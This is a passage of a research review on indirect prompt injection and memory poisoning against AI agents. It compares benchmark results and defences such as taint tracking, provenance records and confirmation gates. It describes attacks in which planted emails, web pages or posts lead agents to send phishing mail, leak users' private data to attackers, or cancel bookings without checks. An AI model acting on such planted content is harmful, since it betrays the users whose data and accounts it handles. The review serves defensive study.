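The security company Gray Swan worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers to build a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It uses 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, so the results don't measure how often attacks succeed against browsing agents specifically. Anthropic ran the comparison and published the results.

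Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other GPT-5.6 models had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as their developers offered them, so the difference in safeguards shouldn't have favoured Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't comparable, because some of the attacks came from a competition that had included it.

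Demonstrations on finished products are less reassuring. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) describes how Zenity researchers attacked five AI browsers and extensions and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August. They made Anthropic's Claude extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. With Perplexity's Comet, they used a malicious calendar invitation to take control of the whole computer. The demonstrations have no success rates, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

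They do show that limiting permissions helps. The Comet takeover was possible because the browser could write to files on the user's computer, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. The researchers couldn't get Google's Chrome with Gemini to alter local files, and it opened a malicious address only when they disguised the address. Of the five companies, only Google fixed every flaw the researchers reported.

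*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on advanced models from every provider. Its benchmark covers long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work. The results give reason to doubt that the problem is solved, but they don't show how often browsing agents fail.

### Attackers who adapt

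An attacker who fails once can try again with different wording. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some situations therefore seem to resist repeated attacks, but the single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can retry.

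In early 2026, VentureBeat reported similar results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's later computer-use test also allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 1 of 14 against Opus 5. In coding, however, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 without safeguards and in 4 of 40 with probes.

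Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know which system they face and are easier to detect when they try repeatedly. An attacker who uses a public web page can partly avoid both problems, because every agent that visits gives them another attempt without their having to return to the same victim.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, and says that attackers have so far succeeded without much more effort. The Opus 5 results count against the claim about effort, because an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had far less success than against earlier models. The attacker still succeeded in some scenarios, so the results don't disprove the conjecture.

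New wording can get past a detector or persuade a model, but it can't change a fixed limit such as a list of permitted sites. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow or a route that they don't cover, as in the Claude Code case.

### How researchers match defences to attacks

*A Survey on Agentic Security* assigns one main attack class and one main defence to each of 81 papers. If every attack class had an established defence, most papers about that class would use it.

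The target is a rough guide to the choice of defence against agent manipulation, which includes the misuse of tools and permissions. Monitoring by another language model is the main defence in 10 of the 18 papers on it. Defences against prompt injection are more varied. Of 30 papers, 8 rely mainly on structured queries, which keep instructions and outside data in separate fields, and 7 on limited permissions. For poisoning and data extraction, the most common defence is input filtering, with 4 of 15 papers.

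These figures count research papers and don't measure which defences work. The survey's classes also differ from Franklin and colleagues' targets, so the mapping is only an indirect test of the target scheme.

The survey also found that monitors outside the agent's main model were the most common type of defence in most attack classes, including manipulation, injection and poisoning, which is closer to what the boundary view predicts. But in 72 of the 92 defence papers, the main defence acts before the model processes its input, and it acts afterwards in only 20. Research has therefore concentrated on the earlier stage, while the action checks that seem to account for much of Anthropic's result come later.

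The costs are often unknown. Only 18 of the 92 papers report security, task performance, delay and computing cost together.

The table sets out the best evidence for each defence against attacks within one session.

| Class | Defence | Best evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Removing hidden text | Indirect: three removable hiding places carried 39 of 41 successful attacks in Verma and Yadav's test | Visible instructions, necessary labels and cloaked pages |
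| Perception and control | Trained detectors | Anthropic's probes cut attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding, but by under 30% in computer use | False claims without instructions |
| Reasoning | Consistency checks | SUPERVISOR cut AgentBait attacks by 78.1% | Claims with no reliable source to compare |
| Reasoning | Cited sources | No measured result | Actions taken before the user checks |
| Perception and control | Training the model | Browser attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5, against 31.5% on Opus 4.8; Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of training | Repeated attempts and unfamiliar settings |
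| Perception and control | Separating plans from page text | IPIGuard cut attack success to below 1% | False values and tasks that depend on what pages show |
| Any class that leads to a forbidden action | Site limits and confirmation | Case reports only | Harm on permitted sites and careless approval |
| Any class that leads to a suspicious action | Action monitors | Attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08% with a monitor and probes together | Harmful actions that match the user's task |

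A defender can choose a remedy based on the attack's class in two cases: cleaning the page if the attack uses hidden text, and checking claims if it uses false information. The distinction between perception and control is much less useful, because most defences against planted instructions work on both the hidden and visible versions of the phone-case attack.

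## Is memory poisoning a separate problem or delayed prompt injection?

Researchers disagree about whether good defences against prompt injection would also protect an agent's memory. Developers should concentrate on what the agent reads if memory poisoning is only delayed prompt injection. If it is a separate problem, they also need to protect the memory itself, even in an agent that ignores every instruction on a web page.

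### The argument on each side

One argument for treating memory poisoning as delayed prompt injection is that the agent has to read the attacker's text before any of it can reach memory. A seller or a stranger sending an email can't write to that memory directly. A defence that stopped every injection when the agent read the text would therefore leave nothing harmful to store. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes its own memory attack as a two-stage indirect prompt injection.

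The case for treating memory poisoning as a separate problem is that some payloads, such as the false Wi-Fi guide described by Dash and colleagues, contain no instruction for a filter to find. The harm also comes later, when the page is gone and the user's new request is innocent.

Stored text may also come back in a more trusted position. Das and colleagues point out that the software often adds memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. Many defences check only tool results, and developers train models to trust the system prompt more than those results. In eTAMP, the payload came back as part of the agent's own past conversation.

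The argument from planted facts is weaker than it looks, because false passages also misled the agents tested by Zhan and colleagues, which had no persistent memory. Planted facts therefore show that instruction filters are incomplete, but not that memory poisoning is a separate problem. The argument also depends on what a "perfect" defence removes. The Wi-Fi guide would get past a defence that removed every instruction, and nobody knows how to build one that removes every falsehood, which is what it would take to stop it.

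The change of position is specific to memory. It may explain a result in the tests by Patlan and colleagues, where text placed in the plan or memory often got past defences that had weakened attacks through web pages.

### Where a memory defence can act

A defence can act at any step of a payload's route through memory, or after someone discovers the attack.

| Stage | What the defence does | Main weakness |
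|---|---|---|
| Writing | Screens new entries, scores their risk, asks the user to confirm them, or refuses to save outside text | The agent may forget useful things it has read |
| Storage | Records where each entry came from and detects tampering | A label does nothing unless something enforces it |
| Retrieval | Filters entries or checks them against one another | Harmful entries can look ordinary |
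| Action | Stops low-trust memories from authorising payments, messages and other sensitive steps | Can block legitimate tasks that need outside information |
| After discovery | Traces the payload's effects, deletes entries or restores an earlier copy of the memory | Can't undo what the agent has already done |

### Trojan Hippo

Das and colleagues tested defences at three of these stages: writing, retrieval and action. They built a simulated assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends email. The attacker sends one message, and the software saves its payload when the assistant reads the message. Nothing happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, in a later session. The payload then makes the assistant email the user's words to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker.

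An automated search produced the malicious emails, optimising a separate attack for each defence over up to 40 rounds. In each round, one model generated eight variants, the software tried them on the assistant, and another model analysed what had gone wrong. The final tests used new wording and personal details.

The researchers compared four kinds of memory: a list of facts that the model updates; Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations; a searchable store of past conversations cut into short pieces; and a running history that drops its oldest text when full. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows the attack's success rate, then the average success rate on ordinary tasks.

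| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Searchable store | Running history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Save only the user's messages | Not tested | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Save nothing after reading email | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
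| Block sending after contact with outside text | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Without a defence, the attack's success did not steadily decline over the 100 sessions, although it depended heavily on the order of the sessions. Results for GPT-5-mini were less consistent, with success rates from 15% to 85% without a defence. The defences reduced these rates to zero except in one case, where the rate was still 15% with the length limit.

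Some kinds of ordinary tasks failed completely, which the average scores don't show. Saving only the user's messages makes the assistant forget its own suggestions, so Gemini's success on tasks that needed them fell from 95% to 25% with the searchable store. Saving nothing once the assistant had read email made it fail every task that relied on remembering something from such a session. Blocking messages stopped the assistant from replying to an email it had just read.

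The length limit is meant to separate the payload's trigger from its instruction, so that the search retrieves only one of them. It was the weakest defence because the attacker could write a shorter payload.

The blocking rule is the only one of the four with a proof. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads outside text or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. During that time, anything the assistant saves is also tainted, and the software refuses to send messages. The attack works only if the assistant retrieves the payload, but retrieving it taints the session, so the software blocks the leak.

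The same rule also stops an ordinary prompt injection, because reading the malicious email taints the session immediately. One control therefore covers both attacks, which supports the delayed-injection view. Only the label is specific to memory, because it has to stay with the entry between sessions. The rule would greatly hinder a browsing agent, since nearly all its sessions involve outside text and many end with submitting a form.

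The proof also depends on the software applying the rule everywhere. *PerMIT* reran the benchmark with the blocking rule in place, and the attack still succeeded in 2 of 20 cases with the model GLM-5 in each of two memory systems. One of the email search tools had not passed the session's tainted status to the component that blocks messages.

Das and colleagues claim that stored payloads get past reading-time defences. This is plausible, but they did not test any such defences.

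### From a stored instruction to a leak

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured whether models that store a malicious instruction later obey it. Each run had four sessions, and the software cleared the conversation after each one. In the first session, the user told the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. The document collection contained a fake rule about forwarding outgoing emails to an outside address. The next two sessions were unrelated, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a project email.

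Leong tested 29 model versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them ten times each. Seven leaked the project document in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven leaked it in some runs. Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 leaked it in one of ten runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 leaked it in all ten.

Three models often stored the attacker's address but never leaked anything. Leong then gave them a different final request, which supplied the project news and asked them to send the email as well as write it.

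| Model | Address stored, original test | Leaks when asked for a draft | Leaks when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

In the original test, these models had sent almost no email, so they had little opportunity to leak. A stored instruction that looks harmless may take effect later, when a task allows the agent to act on it.

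Leaks also depended on what the model wrote in memory. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where they had stored a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the other 23, where they had stored a warning, a note to verify the rule, or nothing about the address. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 sometimes stored the address in the main test, but only inside security warnings, and never leaked.

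These results fit the delayed-injection view quite well, because the model's judgement when it first read the rule was closely related to whether harm followed. The pattern doesn't prove cause and effect, since a model that writes a warning may also be more careful later. The test also made storage easy, because the user explicitly asked the agent to save rules and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious.

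The figures come from an October 2026 revision that corrected a fault in the memory tool. The fault had discarded the attacker's rule, which made some models look safe. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the fault and in all ten without it.

### Filters, warnings and blocked memories

Leong also tested six defences on nine open-weight models chosen because they stored and obeyed the instruction in earlier tests. Two of the nine gave unstable results in later checks. For the other seven, five of the defences left the success rate at 100%:

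- Two filters checked the user's request, which never contained the payload.
- A small classifier and a small language model checked retrieved documents but didn't recognise the fake rule.
- Extra safety rules in the agent's instructions failed to stop it from obeying the stored rule.

Three more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the malicious document in all 50 trials and never flagged a harmless compliance document. This suggests that the small filters failed because they were poor detectors, not because reading time is the wrong moment to check. However, every trial used the same malicious document, which contained an explicit instruction. Leong also tested these models only as judges of single documents, not as part of a working agent.

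The sixth defence removed the tool that lets the agent recall stored values, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all seven models. But in a separate test, some models searched the company's documents again and found the original rule. Mistral Large 3 leaked in 39 of 40 runs this way. A browsing agent could likewise return to a malicious page, so blocking its memory may not be enough while the page is still online.

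In a further experiment, the software labeled each recalled value as unvalidated, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both leaked in all 50 of their runs. A direct order not to follow rules from memory prevented the leak in every GPT-5.1 run but in no GPT-4.1 mini run. A provenance label may therefore have no effect if the model is free to ignore it.

### Tracing a memory to its source

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses software outside the model to enforce the label. It gives each memory a digital signature that identifies which user, agent or tool wrote it, and keeps a log that makes later tampering detectable.

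Signatures alone can miss poisoned memories. If an agent reads a malicious page and saves its own summary, the agent's signature on the summary is genuine. The system therefore also records each entry's lineage, meaning which earlier entries influenced it and how strongly. If a chain of strong links connects a memory to an outside source, the system treats the memory as untrusted. The agent can still recall it, but the system blocks any sensitive action that relies on it.

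The difficult part is deciding which links are strong. In one test, Ouyang and Hou assumed that the measured strength of each successive link falls as the agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries:

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

Here $w_K$ is the strength of link $K$. The first link scores 0.9 and the fifth about 0.22. If the system counts only links above 0.3 as strong, it can follow the payload through four summaries but loses it at the fifth. With a lower cut-off, the system would follow the chain further but would probably also mark more harmless memories as untrusted.

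The system completely stopped three types of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped only one. However, the attacks were scripted and didn't adapt to the defence, and the main test didn't use a real language model. In another test, with a real model and a deliberately vulnerable set-up, all six banking attacks succeeded without lineage and none succeeded with it.

### PerMIT's confirmation gate

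*PerMIT* keeps untrusted memories away from the main model, which controls the agent's tools. A separate model without tools searches the memory. The main model receives only a reference to any untrusted result, so it can pass the result on but not read it.

The main model has to go through a confirmation gate to read the content or use it in a sensitive action. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another language model then accepts or rejects it. Text the user typed doesn't need confirmation.

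The researchers proved two properties and checked the core of both proofs with software. One is that every value used in a sensitive action was either typed by the user or approved for that tool. The other concerns the agent's behaviour. Suppose two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, start in the same state, with the same user input and random choices, but contain different untrusted text. Then

$$D(\rho_1) = D(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

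where $D$ is everything displayed at the gate, including the decisions, and $B$ is everything the main model does. If the displays and decisions are identical, the hidden text can't have changed the agent's behaviour.

The proofs don't cover whether the decisions at the gate are good, so an approved claim may still be false. Approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, even for another purpose, so an email address approved for one message could receive a different message without another check.

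The researchers tested the system on Trojan Hippo, with the payload already in memory. They also compared it with their own versions of two defences that check retrieved memories. A-MemGuard (Wei et al., 2025) compares the reasoning that each memory leads to and looks for disagreement. The other defence, an auditor, checks each memory separately. As before, each cell shows attack success, then average success on ordinary tasks. The first three rows use the searchable store.

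| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 86% | 10% / 73% | 80% / 68% | 20% / 99% |
| A-MemGuard | 0% / 61% | 15% / 73% | 70% / 66% | 25% / 84% |
| Auditor | 0% / 72% | 5% / 72% | 0% / 68% | 0% / 92% |
| *PerMIT*, gate accepts everything | 0% / 97% | 10% / 93% | 10% / 91% | 0% / 89% |
| *PerMIT*, agent's own model decides | 0% / 93% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 91% | 0% / 83% |

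A-MemGuard made little difference with these four models, but it cut attack success from 35% to 10% with another, Qwen-3.6-27B. Comparing memories could fail if several poisoned entries agree, or if the agent has no other memories on the subject.

The attack never worked on Claude, so the Claude column gives no evidence of extra protection. For Kimi, attack success fell from 80% to 10% even when the gate accepted everything. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the rest of the design, perhaps because the model that searches memory often left out or rejected the payload.

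The zero rates in the last row are encouraging, but each set-up appears to have had only 20 cases. Zero successes in 20 independent cases could still be compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The tests also didn't include a search for payloads that could fool the model at the gate.

The system also searches memory differently, so its higher scores on ordinary tasks don't show that confirmation has no effect on performance. A fairer comparison keeps that search and replaces the model's decisions with perfect ones. Against that baseline, letting the agent's model decide lowered average task success by zero to six percentage points. The model rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests at the gate. Two smaller models rejected 8% to 32%, depending on the agent. Nobody measured how much time the confirmations would take a human user or how often people would approve a bad value.

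Shared memory adds the risk that one person's mistake will affect everyone. In the shared version of the system, an entry becomes available without further checks after ten users or agents approve it, and a panel of 31 settles disputes. Suppose honest reviewers catch a poisoned entry 60% of the time and the attacker controls two identities, one of which can join the panel. The researchers calculate that at most 0.9% of attempts to promote a poisoned entry would succeed. The risk rises if the reviewers make the same mistakes, as agents running on similar models might.

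### When ordinary evidence becomes a rule

Provenance is hardest to use when the agent's memory system changes what a statement means. *BMA* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example called a Backchain Memory Attack. The attacker can edit one short passage in a source the agent reads, but can't write to the agent's memory or influence later tasks.

In one case, the passage was a report about a single cancelled booking. The memory system turned it into a general procedure that put the reservation code first. When a later customer wanted to cancel, the agent cancelled the booking before checking the customer's identity. The source could describe that one cancellation but had no authority to change the company's procedure.

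To construct an attack, a language model starts with the action the attacker wants, then works out what memory would lead to it and what edit might produce that memory. It first practises on a copy of the system that the researchers can reset. Each failed attempt shows whether the memory didn't form, the search didn't retrieve it, or the agent didn't act on it. In the final test, the attacker gets one edit and no feedback.

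Fan and colleagues use a strict measure that counts an attack only if the expected memory forms, the agent retrieves it, and it causes the chosen action. The action must disappear when the researchers:

- restore the original passage
- hide or delete the resulting memories
- keep only a record of the underlying fact, with its source
- show the agent the edited passage directly instead of the memory made from it

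Their attack passed this test in 18.8% of trials, across 240 scenarios with ten tasks and three models each. The best comparable attack passed in 13.4%. When the researchers counted every harmful action, whatever caused it, the other attack succeeded more often, in 36.5% of trials compared with 31.2% for theirs. Many of the other attack's apparent successes therefore didn't depend on the expected memory.

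The last condition in the list is the best evidence that memory poisoning can be a separate problem. In every attack that passed, the agent behaved properly when it read the edited passage directly and misbehaved only when it used the memory made from it. The memory system did more than delay the passage's effect, because it produced the harmful instruction by turning one report into a rule. A filter at reading time could still flag the edit, but it would have to predict what the memory system would turn an ordinary statement into.

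Defences within the memory system left the attack's success rate at 11.0%. Checking whether the original source had the authority to justify the action reduced it to 2.0%, while 92.1% of legitimate actions still succeeded. This supports checking authority before the agent acts, but the researchers had defined in advance which sources could authorise what. A browsing agent's developer would have to write such rules for many sites and tasks. The attack also used practice runs, which gave it more help than an ordinary web user would have.

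### When a true preference gets the wrong owner

A memory system can also keep a true statement but attach it to the wrong person. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated social network where AI agents share experiences. The attacker's agent posts a conversation with its own user, who says they prefer a certain tool. The post correctly identifies who published it and whose conversation it quotes.

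The victim's agent's memory keeps the claim that "the user" prefers the tool but loses the surrounding context. In that memory, "the user" means the victim, so the preference now appears to be the victim's. The researchers call this a Role Grounding Attack because it changes which person a role refers to.

They tested five memory systems and six models on requests such as finding jobs, homes or weather forecasts. On average, the agents chose the attacker's tool in 92.4% of trials. In a second version, the post also contained a preference for more accurate results, and the attacker presented the tool as needing private information to provide such results. The agents supplied that information in 69.6% of trials.

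The attack wasn't always the most effective one. When GPT-5.6 Terra used the Hindsight memory system, an older method, manipulating a tool's name and description, made the agent choose that tool in 90.0% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the misplaced preference. But the misplaced preference made the agent leak private information in 56.8% of trials, which the older method never did.

A filter that checks the post when the agent reads it would find no order to the victim's agent and no false claim about the victim. Recording who published the post wouldn't be enough to correct the mistake, because the publisher was already known. The memory also needs to record whose preference it is. A rule against letting outside posts authorise the release of private data could still stop the leak, but it might not stop the agent from choosing the attacker's weather tool, since few developers would treat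 that choice as sensitive.

### Cleaning up after an attack

An investigator who discovers a poisoned memory also has to find any copies the agent saved while following the payload. A lineage record helps because the investigator can look up everything that came from the malicious page, including summaries that no longer resemble it.

Without that record, the safer choice is to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. This also removes everything useful the agent has learned since then, and it works only if the investigator knows when the attack began. The source of the attack also has to be dealt with, because agents in Leong's tests found the malicious document again. Deleting or restoring memory doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment.

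### An experiment to settle the dispute

Das and colleagues, Dash and colleagues, and Leong each tested part of the problem, but none combined strong reading-time filters with memory defences in working agents.

A better experiment would use the same agents and payloads in four conditions: no defence, a reading-time defence, a memory defence, and both together. The payloads should include explicit instructions, planted facts, single events that the agent might turn into rules, and someone else's true preferences. Attackers should have the same opportunity to adapt in every condition.

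Let $a_R$ be the attack success rate with only the reading-time defence, and $a_{RM}$ the rate with both. The extra protection from the memory defence is then

$$a_R - a_{RM}$$

If this difference is close to zero for every type of payload, and the reading-time defence has already made attacks rare, memory poisoning is mostly delayed injection. If the memory defence still prevents many attacks with some types of payload, agents need separate protection against at least those types. The researchers would also need to measure how well the agent performs ordinary tasks in each condition, since a defence could prevent attacks by stopping the agent from remembering anything useful.

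The experiment should also separate delay from the effects of storage. For each payload, one group of agents would get the later request while the original text was still in the context. A second group would get it in a new session, with the original text supplied again as a web page. A third would receive the same text as a memory, and a fourth would receive the memory system's summary of it. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether agents trust stored text more, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of summarising it.

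The test would need to be larger than most existing ones. If the reading-time defence left 5% of attacks successful and adding the memory defence reduced this to 1%, researchers would need about 280 independent trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
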